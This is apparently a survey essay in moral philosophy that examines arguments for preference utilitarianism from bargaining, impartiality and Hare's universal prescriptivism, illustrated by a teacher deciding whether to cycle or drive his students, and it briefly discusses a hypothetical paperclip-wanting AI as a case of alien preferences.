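| Fallback (Ann, Bob) | Product of gains under X | Product of gains under Y | Nash's rule picks |
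|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 × 2 = 20 | 6 × 5 = 30 | Y |
| (5, 0) | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 | X |

The job offer changes the result, although Ann and Bob value both arrangements as they did before. Ann can now walk away more easily, so Bob has to accept less. If their utilities are on the same scale, a preference utilitarian would choose X with or without the offer, because X totals 12 and Y totals 11. After the offer, Nash's rule also picks X, but only because Ann's bargaining position has improved.

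Nash's rule doesn't need a common scale. If we measure Bob's utility in units a tenth of the size, his figures become 20 and 50. The products with no job offer are then 200 and 300, so the rule still picks Y, but the totals are now 30 and 56, which reverses the utilitarian verdict. This suits contractarians because Ann and Bob can reach an agreement without deciding which of them cares more. For the same reason, we can't infer from their agreement which option would satisfy their preferences most in total.

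Gauthier used a different rule, which *Glaucon's Problem* describes as choosing the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. A person's relative concession is the share of their possible gain that they give up. Before the job offer, Ann gives up 4 of a possible 10 under Y, or 40%, and Bob gives up 3 of a possible 5 under X, or 60%, so the rule picks Y. After the offer, Ann gives up 4 of a possible 5 under Y, or 80%, so the rule picks X. The two rules can give different results in other cases, but both depend on the fallback.

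Gauthier tried to keep some bargaining advantages from shaping morality. He imagined ideally rational bargainers, so that nobody gains by negotiating better, and had them choose principles before society has given anyone an advantage. In *Morals by Agreement*, he also excluded advantages that people gain by making others worse off. But his bargainers know their own talents and interests, and those with rare talents can use them to get better terms.

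These restrictions make the bargain fairer, but self-interest doesn't clearly support them. A landowner who does well under the present laws may have no selfish reason to bargain as if he owned nothing. Gauthier argued that people won't willingly keep terms that others have forced on them. This gives the powerful some reason for restraint, but how much depends on how much trouble the weak can cause.

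### Binmore's evolutionary version

The economist Ken Binmore wants to explain how people came to have ideas of fairness, and he doesn't ask anyone to bargain from an imaginary starting point. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore 2007) begins with animals that share food to insure themselves against hunger. A hunter who has more than he can eat this week shares it and expects others to do the same when he is unlucky. Nobody has to enforce this, because a hunter who stops sharing can expect the others to stop sharing with him.

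Game theorists call such an arrangement an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. When people deal with each other repeatedly, there are infinitely many efficient equilibria, which divide the benefits differently. Binmore (2006) argues that fairness norms evolved as a way to settle on one.

In his view, people do this by asking what they would agree to if they didn't know which party they would be. To answer, Ann has to compare being herself under some arrangement with being Bob, so she needs an exchange rate between her utility and his. In a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, Binmore argues that people learn these rates from their culture and tend to copy people who do well.

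In his model, the rates eventually settle at values that give Ann and Bob exactly what they would have got by bargaining face to face under Nash's rule. Binmore says that social evolution will therefore "leach out all moral content" from the procedure. Fairness still matters when circumstances change. If an invention gives Ann and Bob new options, they can apply their old exchange rate to these and agree without a fight. If the new options last, the rate will slowly adjust until it again reflects their bargaining power.

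In one version of the model, Ann and Bob choose the arrangement with the largest weighted sum of their utilities, which is probably as close as self-interest gets to preference utilitarianism. But power determines the weights, so people who have always had poor fallbacks will have weights that reproduce the poor bargains they are used to.

Herbert Gintis, in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006), denies that moral rules are solutions to Nash's bargaining problem. He thinks evolution has given people emotions that lead them to embrace prosocial behaviour. If he is right, Binmore's account of how people behave is too bleak. But the preference principle would still be hard to derive from self-interest, because people would be helping one another partly for other reasons. In any case, Binmore offers fairness norms as a useful tool to readers who share his cultural prejudices, and doesn't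 claim to show that anyone ought to be fair.

### Those who have nothing to offer

If Ann could get 11 on her own, both arrangements would leave her worse off, and she would have no reason to agree to either, even if Bob stood to gain 500. Animals, infants and future people seem to be permanently in Bob's position, since we can greatly help or harm them and they can do little or nothing for us in return. Gauthier accepted in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of mutual benefit.

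Some people exclude these groups for the bad reason that they can't consent to an agreement. The philosopher Eggers points out that modern contractarians have only a hypothetical agreement in mind, so it doesn't matter whether someone can make a real one. We can imagine a rational representative bargaining for a hen, but the representative would have nothing to offer that farmers don't already take.

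Contractarians can also point out that the bargainers care about others. Gauthier counts as an egoist anyone whose values don't simply depend on other people's interests, so a mother can bargain for rules that protect her children because that is what she wants. Most infants and most pets would get a lot of protection this way, but only because someone who can bargain cares about them. An orphan whom nobody wants would have no claim of his own, at least until he was old enough to be useful.

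Gauthier appealed to the overlap between generations to account for future people. The old have to cooperate with the young, who will later have to cooperate with people not yet born, and so on. This gives each generation some reason not to use up everything it has. The argument works less well for harms that take a long time to appear. If we bury waste that will start leaking in five hundred years, nobody we will ever bargain with has a selfish reason to object.

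Contractarians could avoid these results by hiding from the bargainers what they will be able to contribute, but that replaces self-interest with impartiality. They could also say mutual benefit explains only part of morality, and we owe kindness to animals for some other reason. This second reply is sensible, and Gauthier never promised to save all our moral beliefs, since he suspected traditional morality might be a "ragbag of views". But it doesn't help preference utilitarians, who think a hen's preference counts as much as an equally strong preference of the farmer's.

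### Opportunity instead of preference satisfaction

The economist Robert Sugden is also a contractarian, but he doesn't think the parties should bargain over how far their preferences will be satisfied. In *Measuring Opportunity*, he notes that people often have no stable or consistent preferences, which makes preference satisfaction a poor measure of their interests. He proposes measuring people's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general, whatever theirs turn out to be. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that it is in each person's interest to be able to satisfy any preferences she might come to have, as well as those she has now.

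Someone who orders fish today and steak tomorrow for no clear reason is therefore better off with both on the menu, and we don't have to work out which she really prefers. But if she chooses badly from a long menu, she may not get what she wanted, despite having had plenty of opportunity. It is also unclear how to measure opportunity without relying on preferences, since adding ten dishes that nobody will want hardly seems to benefit anyone.

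Sugden addresses his recommendations to individuals looking for terms they can all accept, not to a planner who wants to do them good. He concludes that a contractarian cannot be a paternalist, meaning someone who would have the government override people's judgment for their own benefit. In *Informed preference consequentialism, contractarianism and libertarian paternalism*, Qizilbash (2020) replies that this isn't true of all contractarians. In John Rawls's contractarian theory, the parties to the agreement accept some paternalistic rules to protect themselves against their own irrationality.

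Qizilbash takes this to show that Sugden's claim is true only of his own kind of contractarianism. Rawls's parties don't know who they are, whereas Sugden's do, and they judge every proposal from their own position. But this difference doesn't fully answer the objection, because people who know themselves well can also want protection. A gambler, for example, might ask casinos to turn him away. Sugden could say that the gambler is directing his own life by asking. That seems right for a scheme people can choose to join, but less so for a law that binds everyone.

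Qizilbash also points out that Sugden's bargain starts from the status quo, which Sugden doesn't require to be fair. This affects what the poor can expect. Sugden favours social insurance so that everyone can expect to benefit from the market. Guala (2020), in *Behavioural Politics*, argues that mutual advantage seems to justify only minimal social insurance, and that people will probably get more because of their expectations and collective bargaining power.

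Self-interest can therefore support rules from which everyone gains, but it doesn't require us to give everyone's preferences equal weight. On a single afternoon, the cycling teacher gains nothing by driving, so self-interest gives him no reason to do it, even though his students' preferences outweigh his. Over a term, he might gladly accept a rule that people hurry when others are waiting, because he doesn't like waiting for students either. How much he would agree to hurry depends on how much he needs their cooperation, and a student who can do nothing for him can't expect him to hurry at all, however much that student hates to wait.

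## What impartiality requires and what it leaves open

Impartiality seems the obvious way to protect a student who has nothing to bargain with. If the teacher must judge the case as he would if he were the one waiting, then her dislike of waiting seemingly must count as much as his dislike of driving, whether or not he needs her cooperation. Impartiality of this kind seems very close to preference utilitarianism.

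Impartiality does rule out giving a preference extra weight because it is one's own. If the teacher doubles his own preference for that reason, he cycles. If he and John then swap places, John has the bicycle and the preference of +4, while the teacher waits with John's −3. If the teacher still doubles his own preference, he gets 4 − 6 − 2 = −4 and concludes that John ought to drive. The verdict has reversed even though the only change is which man is in which position.

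### Rules that pass the test

It rules out surprisingly little else. Here are five rules the teacher might use in the original case:

| Rule | If he drives | If he cycles | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy the greatest total strength of preference | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 | Drive |
| Satisfy the greatest number of people | 2 people | 1 person | Drive |
| Keep the largest single frustration as small as possible | 4 | 3 | Cycle |
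| Frustrate the greatest total strength of preference | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Cycle |
| Promote health, whatever people want | No exercise | Some exercise | Probably cycle |

None of these verdicts changes when the teacher and John swap places. The first four rules depend on the strengths and directions of the preferences but not on who has them, and the fifth does not depend on preferences at all.

Adding strengths and counting heads happen to give the same answer here. If the teacher's preference had strength 6, adding would favour cycling by 6 to 5, but two of the three people would still want him to drive. The third rule can be much harsher on large groups. If a hundred students were waiting, each with a preference of strength 3 against the bicycle, he should still cycle under that rule, because no student minds as much as he does.

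The fourth rule is absurd, but it isn't biased, because someone who follows it treats everyone equally badly. To explain what is wrong with it, we have to say that frustrating people is bad, or that their preferences give us reasons to satisfy them, and neither claim follows from impartiality.

"Impartiality" can fairly mean equal concern for everyone, which rules out deliberately frustrating people. But concern for John might mean caring about his health, his character, how he feels or what he wants, and these can conflict. Equal concern requires the teacher to care about John as much as about Mary, but doesn't settle which of these things he should care about.

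Even a rule that lets people favour themselves can pass the swapping test. If whoever is travelling may choose how to travel, the teacher may cycle, and so may John when the bicycle is his. A utilitarian has to exclude this rule too, so the argument for preference utilitarianism needs something stronger than the test.

### Singer's universal standpoint

Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher best known for his work on animals and global poverty, tried to supply it in *Practical Ethics* (1979). He held that ethical judgments require a universal standpoint, from which the fact that an interest is mine doesn't make it count for more. (Hare treats this universalizability as a feature of moral language.)

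Singer's argument starts with someone who hasn't yet begun to think ethically and is making a decision based only on how each option would affect her own interests. Singer defines interests broadly, so that anything she desires is in her interests unless it conflicts with her other desires. Once she thinks ethically, she has to extend her concern for her own interests to the interests of everyone her decision affects. She therefore weighs all their interests and chooses whatever best serves them overall.

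He called the argument persuasive but not conclusive. He described utilitarianism as a minimal position that we reach by universalizing self-interested choice, and thought that people who want to add further ideals, such as rights or the sanctity of life, have to give reasons for doing so.

Under the resulting principle, equal consideration of interests, similar interests count equally, whoever has them. This can require unequal treatment. In one of Singer's examples, a doctor with two doses of morphine reaches two earthquake victims. One has a crushed leg and is in agony, while the other has a gashed thigh and is in slight pain. The doctor should give both doses to the first victim if the second dose would relieve more pain in that victim than in the other.

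Singer introduces interests in the first stage of his argument, before ethics comes in, by assuming that a person who isn't yet thinking ethically has only her own interests to go on. But a devout woman deciding whether to work on the Sabbath asks what God commands, not what would satisfy her. If she universalizes her reasoning, she'll conclude that everyone should keep the Sabbath, not that she should weigh everyone's interests.

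Singer's broad definition lets him count her wish to obey God as one of her interests. But this changes her reason, because she thinks God's command would matter even if she stopped wanting to obey it. The teacher might say something similar about his ride. He began with the sunshine, and a thoughtful friend who universalizes that reason will want people to enjoy good weather, whether or not they most prefer it.

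Adding up people's interests requires more than impartiality. Someone choosing for herself can accept a bad morning for a good afternoon because she gets both. When she extends her concern to other people, one person may have the bad morning and another the good afternoon. She could consider everyone's interests equally and still give priority to whoever would lose most.

### From preferences to pleasure

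Singer later gave up preference utilitarianism. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself.

Singer's change of view had a lot to do with objectivity. He had been influenced by Hare, who held that moral judgments prescribe and do not state facts about an independent moral reality. If there are no such facts, people's preferences are a natural basis for a moral theory. Parfit's *On What Matters* then helped persuade Singer that there are objective truths about what we have reason to do and want. Someone who accepts this can ask whether a thing is worth wanting, and it becomes much less obvious why we should satisfy preferences for things that aren't. De Lazari-Radek and Singer followed the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick in looking to conscious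 experience for what is worth wanting.

Singer remained just as impartial after he moved from one account of people's good to another. The universal standpoint is compatible with both accounts.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had defended that standpoint in a 2012 article. Sidgwick had found it self-evident that each person's good matters equally, a principle de Lazari-Radek and Singer call universal benevolence. But he also found it rational for people to pursue their own good, and he could not reconcile the two. De Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to resolve the conflict by appealing to evolution. Natural selection would have favoured creatures who put themselves and their families first, whether or not this was right, which casts doubt on our intuitions in favour of partiality. It is harder to see how selection could have produced a belief in equal concern for strangers, so they attributed that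 belief to reason.

In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) grants de Lazari-Radek and Singer these claims about evolution but argues that they still can't reach the conclusion they want. Universal benevolence requires us to treat everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good is. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit this, and Kahane replies that the principle gives no guidance without a theory of well-being.

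Evolution explains our beliefs about well-being even more easily than it explains our partiality. Creatures that enjoyed breaking their bones would have left few descendants, so we would believe that pain is bad whether or not it was. If an evolutionary origin discredits our preference for our own children, it should also discredit our belief that suffering is bad. But if we can keep that belief because it still seems true on reflection, people who favour their own children can defend that preference in the same way.

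Going back to preferences wouldn't help. Kahane thinks evolution can probably explain our beliefs about the value of fulfilling our desires nearly as easily as our beliefs about pleasure and pain. The views most likely to survive evolutionary debunking are odd ones, such as the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation.

A hedonist might answer that we don't need to trust an evolved belief about pain, because we directly feel that pain is bad. Kahane takes this reply seriously. But he distinguishes knowing what pain is like from perceiving that it is bad, and evolution could explain why we move from the first to the second. His criticism seems decisive against using evolution to discredit only some beliefs about value. It doesn't refute universal benevolence, and he advises utilitarians to defend their theory on other grounds.

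### Is preference satisfaction neutral?

A different argument for satisfying preferences starts from the fact that people disagree about how to live. If officials have to promote people's good impartially, perhaps they should give people whatever they want instead of deciding what is good for them.

de Vita, in *Individual preferences and social justice*, rejects this argument but first explains its appeal. An official has one basket of goods and two equally needy people. She knows that one of them drinks and might trade the basket for alcohol. Neutrality forbids her to favour the other person on the ground that sobriety is a better way of life. Harsanyi held, similarly, that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants, though he meant their wants when well informed and thinking clearly.

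Hedonists can't offer this kind of neutrality. When Freud was dying of cancer, he refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to having a clouded mind. A hedonist may have to say that he chose the worse option for himself, while a preference theorist can defer to his preference.

Rawls considers the neutrality argument in his chapter in Sen and Williams's volume. He grants that a democratic society could hardly organise its institutions around salvation or artistic excellence, since its citizens disagree about them. A utilitarian may then propose satisfaction as the one good everybody can share. Rawls replies that this is also a view of the good, and a demanding one for people to accept.

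A society might contain one group that loves quiet contemplation of nature and another that loves risk and rivalry, each rather despising the other's way of life. Rawls argues that to compare their satisfaction for purposes of justice, the utilitarian needs a ranking of whole lives that everyone accepts, covering people's aims and characters as well as their possessions. A nature lover who accepted the ranking would have a reason to become an adventurer if that life ranked higher. Rawls calls people who are prepared to give up their deepest commitments in this way "bare persons", which most people with serious convictions are not.

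Barry raises a related objection in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). He defends the value of satisfying wants in *Rationality and Want-Satisfaction*, but he objects to treating people's conceptions of the good as preferences. Someone who campaigns to save a forest thinks the forest is worth saving. If an official records this belief as a want of strength 7 and weighs it against the loggers' wants, the official assumes that the forest matters only as much as people want it to, which the campaigner rejects. The campaigner may accept losing the vote, but she has no reason to regard the official's method as neutral.

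Preference satisfaction is neutral in that it doesn't rank contemplation above adventure, but it still assumes a particular account of why either matters, which is that people prefer it.

Rawls and de Vita think officials can avoid ranking ways of life without measuring satisfaction. Suppose one man is content with milk, bread and beans, while another is miserable without expensive wines and exotic dishes. A rule that made them equally satisfied would give the second man more money. Rawls would instead give people fair shares of primary goods, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income, and expect them to adjust their tastes to what they can afford. De Vita points out that we can refuse the second man extra money without calling his tastes inferior, because we are judging only what he can claim from others.

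This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, but primary goods aren't perfectly neutral either. They are more useful to someone who wants to start a business than to someone who wants to live in a monastery. Barry's own theory, which seeks rules that people with different conceptions of the good could all accept, faces a similar complaint. Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, reports Matt Matravers's objection that the theory depends on a substantial commitment to human equality. Barry accepts that he is working out what follows for people who share that commitment. A preference utilitarian could make the same concession, but would then have to defend preference satisfaction on its merits, not as the only neutral criterion.

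### The man and his monument

Harsanyi's case of the man who risked his life for an education suggests that society should give priority to what people want most. An example in Scanlon's *Preference and urgency* (1975) makes this harder to believe. A man is willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. By the usual measure, he wants the monument more than he wants to eat properly. Scanlon denies that this gives him as strong a claim to strangers' help with the monument as he would have to their help in getting enough to eat.

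Scanlon adds that this is so even if both kinds of help would cost other people the same. So a preference utilitarian can't answer him by pointing out that monuments are expensive. Saying that hungry people usually want food very badly doesn't help either, since this man ranks the monument first. Suppose we can help either him, whose preference for his monument has strength 8, or a neighbour, whose preference for an adequate diet has strength 7. If nobody else is affected, preference utilitarianism implies that we should pay for the monument.

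We can admire the man's devotion, agree that the monument would give his life meaning, and still think that the neighbour has the stronger claim. Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to assistance, but denies that the strength of his preference determines how strong that claim is.

Bruenig (2013), in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, objects to using the passage to argue for giving poor people food instead of cash. In his view, a cash transfer is income that people are owed, not aid, and if the rich may spend their income on monuments, so may the poor. This is a reasonable point about how to pay people, but it doesn't contradict Scanlon's main claim. One can hold both that the man may spend his fair share on a monument and that wanting one doesn't entitle him to a larger share.

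A preference utilitarian could accept the result and say that our intuition merely reflects how unusual the man is. Scanlon thinks we do in fact judge the urgency of people's claims by an objective standard, but he concedes that the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, if food is urgent because people owe it to one another, its urgency can't also explain why they owe it.

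### Justifying an act to each person

Scanlon's contractualism, set out in his chapter of Sen and Williams's volume, makes this standard part of a wider theory. On his account, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. People's well-being matters because they could reasonably reject rules that gave it no weight. But others may reasonably refuse to count every desire, or to weigh desires by their strength.

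The word "unforced" separates this theory from a bargain for mutual advantage. Ann can't get better terms from Bob merely because she has a job offer and can walk away. Scanlon also asks what people could reasonably reject rather than what they could reasonably accept, because a self-sacrificing person's willingness to accept terrible burdens doesn't show that a rule imposing them is fair.

To see how this differs from adding, suppose that under one rule a thousand people have a well-being of 11 and one person has a well-being of 1, while under another rule all of them have 10. The first rule has the higher total, 11,001 against 10,010. But the person at the bottom is 9 worse off under the first rule than under the second, while everyone else is only 1 worse off under the second. If we compare people one at a time, she seems to have a reasonable objection to the first rule, and nobody has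 a comparable objection to the second.

In Scanlon's theory, the worst-off person's objection doesn't always prevail. It is weaker if she isn't badly off to begin with, or if helping her a little would greatly burden someone else. So the theory isn't equivalent to the rule about the largest frustration, and it doesn't require the teacher to cycle just because 4 is more than 3. He would have to consider what the numbers represent. The teacher's ride may be a good enough reason to keep John waiting if John is only bored, but not if he will miss his last train.

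Comparing people one at a time has its own drawback. A hundred students waiting in the rain seem to matter more than one, even if no individual's complaint is any greater. Scanlon says that some questions may properly depend on totals but leaves open how totals would enter his theory. The word "reasonably" also raises a worry. Cross reports Richard Arneson's complaint that Scanlon's test, as Barry uses it, amounts only to following the rules that have the best moral reasons behind them. Scanlon admits that he describes the idea of reasonable rejection without reducing it to anything simpler. His theory is therefore less precise than utilitarianism but no less impartial.

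### Agents whose preferences are alien to us

Scanlon's theory covers more than beings who can make agreements. For morality to apply to a being, he thinks, it must at least make sense to talk about justifying our actions to it. This requires that the being has a point of view and that things can go well or badly for it in ways comparable to how they go for us. A hen that feels pain seems to meet these conditions, but a tomato plant doesn't.

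Harder cases involve agents with definite preferences but nothing we would recognise as a good life. The standard example is an AI system that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it is conscious and cares intensely about paperclips. If we wanted to do it a kindness, it would much rather we made a few paperclips it would never see than gave it some pleasure.

If we give it pleasure anyway, we seem to be serving our values instead of its own. Likewise, if a friend asks you to spend her birthday money on famine relief, and you buy her a spa weekend because that would be better for her, she may fairly wonder whom you were trying to please. Someone who believes in objective truths about well-being can at least say that the spa really is better for her. Someone who thinks that all such judgments ultimately rest on what people value can't say this, because on that view the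 disagreement is only between your values and hers.

Impartiality is one of the strongest attractions of preference utilitarianism, but it becomes much less appealing when it requires larger sacrifices. Making a few paperclips for people who want them seems a harmless way of being nice. But if there were enough paperclip enthusiasts in distant galaxies, treating their preferences impartially would require us to turn hospitals into paperclip factories, even if the enthusiasts would never find out. If enough of them wanted someone to suffer instead, the same impartiality could in principle let their preferences outweigh the victim's.

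Impartiality also doesn't determine whose preferences to include. We can describe a chess program as wanting to win, but few people feel obliged to let it. If we count only the preferences of conscious agents, we need to explain why consciousness should matter in a theory where a preference can be satisfied without affecting anyone's experience. Including merely possible agents makes the problem worse, since for every possible agent who wants more paperclips, another wants fewer.

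On a more moderate view, we should give a lot of weight to what others want, especially those who share our world, but keep some views of our own about which lives and experiences are worth promoting. We would then help the paperclip enthusiast when that requires little sacrifice, and save the hospitals when helping would require a lot. We would no longer serve every agent entirely on its own terms. We might also have reasons to accommodate alien agents so that we can trade and live peacefully with them, but those reasons depend partly on what the agents can do for us, and an agent with no power would have to rely on our benevolence.

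## Hare's argument from the meaning of "ought"

The teacher can pass the swapping test while ignoring what John and Mary want. Richard Hare thought the teacher couldn't keep ignoring what they want if he understood the word "ought" and fully knew what it was like to be in their position.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare imagines a driver who wants to park but finds a bicycle in the way. Hare first supposes that the bicycle is the driver's own. Moving it would be a moderate nuisance and having nowhere to park would be a serious one, so he moves it. Hare then supposes that the bicycle belongs to someone else, who would mildly prefer him not to touch it, and argues that the driver should decide in the same way. If the driver fully knows how much the owner minds, he will come to want, just as strongly, that the bicycle not be moved if he were in the owner's position. He still wants the space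 more, so he concludes that he ought to move the bicycle.

The owner should reach the same conclusion. At first he wants his bicycle left alone, but when he imagines being the driver, he acquires a stronger wish to park. The disagreement between the two people has become a conflict between two wishes within each of them, and both settle it the same way.

Applied to the teacher and John, the argument runs as follows:

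1. If the teacher judges that he ought to cycle, he prescribes cycling for every case exactly like this one, including an imaginary case in which he is the one waiting, with John's wants.
2. If he fully knows how much John dislikes waiting, he now has an equally strong preference against cycling in that imaginary case.
3. So he has conflicting preferences, and he should settle the conflict as he would any other conflict among his own preferences, by going with the stronger side.

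Hare thought that the same procedure worked for any number of people, and that anyone who followed it carefully would end up judging as a preference utilitarian does. (He didn't expect people to go through it every day, and thought they should usually rely on simple rules.)

### What "ought" means

Hare called his theory universal prescriptivism. A prescription tells someone what to do, and Hare's test for one is that anyone who sincerely agrees with it will act on it if he can. Gale, in *Hare's Error*, quotes Hare's example of a choice between two hotels. Someone who dislikes looking at the sea can sincerely agree that one hotel faces the sea and still book the other, so "faces the sea" is not prescriptive. But if he agrees that it is the better hotel and then books the other at the same price, he can't really have thought it better, so "better" is prescriptive here. Likewise, if the teacher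 sincerely agrees that he ought to drive, he will drive if he can.

People often seem to fail this test by doing things they believe they ought not to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* calls this everyone's first objection to prescriptivism. Hare replied that such people are psychologically unable to do what they think they ought, or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. That fits some cases, but a teacher who thinks he ought to drive, yet cycles and feels guilty about it, seems both able to drive and sincere. If he is both, Hare's last step wrongly assumes that working out what he most wants, all things considered, settles what he thinks he ought to do.

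Hare also holds that moral judgments are universal. Someone contradicts himself if he judges two cases differently while admitting that they differ only in who is who. A universal judgment can still be very specific. "Never kill people except in self-defence" is as universal as "Never kill people". The teacher may prescribe cycling only for sunny days on which exactly two students are waiting, as long as his prescription doesn't mention himself or anyone else by name.

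### Why Hare thinks he respects the is-ought gap

Hare agreed with Hume that no "ought" follows from an "is". In his first book, *The Language of Morals* (1952), he held that premises that only state facts can't entail an imperative. His own argument is meant to include prescriptions among its premises because, as he wrote in *Moral Thinking*, "to have a preference is to accept a prescription". The teacher's wish to cycle is therefore a premise like "let me cycle", rather than a statement that he wishes to cycle.

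John's preference is harder to include in the argument, because the teacher could know it merely as a fact about John, without prescribing anything. Hare therefore needs the claim in step 2, that anyone who fully knows what it would be like to have John's preference must have the same preference about the case in which he himself is John.

In a long defence of Hare, *Prescriptions and Universalizability* (Elstein 2013) explains that step 2 isn't an ordinary entailment. Nobody can sincerely assert "It's raining, but I don't believe it", even though both halves might be true. Similarly, Hare thinks that the teacher can't fully know what he would want in John's place without now wanting it for that case. The facts about John don't entail what the teacher ought to do, so proofs that descriptive sentences never entail moral ones don't refute Hare. But step 2 takes the teacher from knowing something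 to wanting something, and people who believe in the is-ought gap find that kind of move suspicious. Hare can defend it only by showing that the knowledge requires the preference.

Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, thinks Hare comes close to defining moral words in factual terms but avoids doing so by leaving people free to make no moral judgments and to prefer whatever they like, provided they can universalize it. Munzer adds that the more Hare stresses this freedom, the harder it is for him to criticise anyone's preferences.

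### Conditional reflection

The philosopher Allan Gibbard called the claim in step 2 "conditional reflection". According to this claim, if I fully know what I would prefer in some hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength.

Hare began with suffering. If I'm in pain, I want the pain to stop, and someone who claimed to be suffering without minding it would seem not to understand the word "suffering". Hare thought the same held for imagined suffering, so that if I really grasp how much something would hurt me, I already want to avoid it. He then extended the point to all preferences.

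Hare also argued that the word "I" "is not wholly a descriptive word but in part prescriptive". When the teacher thinks of the person waiting in the imaginary case as himself, he identifies that person and also cares much more about satisfying the person's preferences than he would if it were somebody else.

Conditional reflection is plausible for John's boredom but much less so for preferences that I now regard as corrupt. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008), a blog post, distinguishes what I would want in a situation from what I now want to happen if I'm ever in it. Its author imagines having racist preferences and doesn't want anyone to satisfy them. He hopes instead that his racist self would meet a greater variety of people and change his mind. Hare knew the distinction, but thought that anyone who imagined a preference vividly enough would come to share it.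 The example makes that hard to believe, because the author seems to have imagined the racist preference fully and still doesn't share it. Rabinowicz makes the same objection with a sadist's wish to cause pain.

Mistaken preferences are a problem too. Suppose I preferred strawberry ice cream to chocolate but had mixed up the tubs and asked for the one containing chocolate. Elstein points out that I now want to be given the strawberry in that case. Likewise, if I were a willing heroin addict, I would want heroin, but knowing this doesn't make me now want to be given heroin if I become an addict.

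Elstein therefore restricts the principle. We normally defer to the preferences we'd have in another person's position, because thinking of someone as "I" means taking their interests as our own, and people's preferences are usually a good guide to their interests. When we have a positive reason to think a preference doesn't match the person's interests, we correct it in light of what we know. Elstein also excludes preferences that have no bearing on the person's own life. I can understand that I would want Venice to survive if I cared about it, without now wanting it to survive for the sake of an imaginary self who would never hear what became of it.

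These restrictions make conditional reflection easier to accept, but the argument then supports satisfying people's informed preferences about their own lives, not their preferences as such. Your wish that the sick stranger recover has nothing to do with your interests, so it is excluded along with the wish about Venice. The argument also relies on a view about what people's interests are, whereas Hare had hoped to need only logic and the facts.

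Mane Hajdin has argued that it should change further. If conditional reflection works because we realise what it would be like to have our preferences frustrated, then only frustrations that we would feel should count, and Hare's argument leads to hedonism. Hare seems to have accepted this late in his life. Elstein disagrees, because we can sympathise with someone whose strongest preference is unsatisfied even if she never finds out, like the scientist who wrongly believes that she has solved her problem. Most of us would not want to be in her position, but she isn't suffering, so Hare's starting point in suffering doesn't help him with her case.

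One could defend conditional reflection more weakly, as a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about the meaning of "I". Philosophers have defended a similar principle about beliefs by showing that anyone who violates it can be drawn into a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Rabinowicz notes that this argument won't work for Hare's cases, because the teacher has no chance of occupying exactly John's position and so could never lose a bet about it.

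Hare also hoped that conditional reflection would help with interpersonal comparisons. If the teacher acquires copies of John's and Mary's preferences, he only has to compare preferences of his own. But to acquire a preference as strong as John's, he must already know how strong John's is. Imagination may be his best way of finding out, though it could mislead him without his noticing.

### Why the preferences don't conflict

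If conditional reflection is true, the teacher now has a preference of +4 for cycling in the actual case, −3 in the imaginary case where he is John, and −2 in the imaginary case where he is Mary. Hare treats these preferences as conflicting, but G. F. Schueler (1984) and Ingmar Persson (1989) objected that they don't conflict.

When the bicycle in Hare's example belongs to the driver, his wish to park and his reluctance to move the bicycle concern the same afternoon, and he can't satisfy both. The teacher's three preferences concern different situations. If he cycles, he gets what he wants in the actual case, however much he cares about the imaginary ones. He doesn't frustrate his preference about the case in which he is John, because he isn't John.

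Hare has to appeal to universalizability to answer this. The teacher may not keep one preference about the actual case and another about the imaginary ones, because a moral judgment has to cover them all. Hare suggests that the teacher take one preference, extend it to the other cases, and see whether he still holds it. Elstein thinks that Schueler overlooked this step. The preferences Hare compares both concern the same imaginary case, so they do conflict.

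This works when only two people are involved. If John is the only student waiting, the teacher extends his own preference for cycling, which has a strength of 4, to the case in which he is John. It is stronger than the preference of −3 that he acquired for that case by reflection, so he can prescribe cycling for both cases, as a preference utilitarian would. If John's preference had been −5, it would have been the stronger one, and the teacher would have extended it instead.

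With Mary there as well, the method goes wrong, as Persson pointed out:

| Imaginary or actual case | Preference the teacher has about it | Preference he extends to it | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is himself | +4 | none needed | Cycle |
| He is John | −3 | +4 | Cycle |
| He is Mary | −2 | +4 | Cycle |

The preference for cycling, at 4, is stronger than each of the others, at 3 and 2. The teacher never weighs it against both at once, because those two belong to different cases. The teacher therefore prescribes cycling everywhere, although the preferences against it add up to 5.

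In a choice between two options, this method always satisfies the strongest single preference, however many weaker ones oppose it. The rule of minimizing the largest frustration does the same, so Hare had arrived at a rival of the utilitarianism he wanted to derive.

### Attempts to fill the gap

Persson suggested that the teacher pretend not to know which of the three cases is actual. If each has a one-in-three chance, the expected utility of cycling is (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so he should drive. Harsanyi had already used this equal-chance model in his argument for utilitarianism.

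The veil gives the right total, but Persson himself saw that it doesn't suit Hare, who wanted to show what a rational person who knows all the relevant facts must prescribe, and the teacher knows that he is the one with the bicycle. Rabinowicz sums up the problem as "pretence in, pretence out": if we only pretend to accept the premises, we have no reason to actually accept the conclusion. Hare agreed that the veil was foreign to his theory and tried another solution, which neither Rabinowicz nor Elstein finds satisfactory.

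In 1996 Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed that the teacher revise his preferences. He begins with the set (+4, −3, −2). A moral judgment has to be the same for every case, so he needs a set of the form (*x*, *x*, *x*). They suggested he choose the uniform set closest to his original one, just as someone who has to give up some beliefs should usually change as few as possible.

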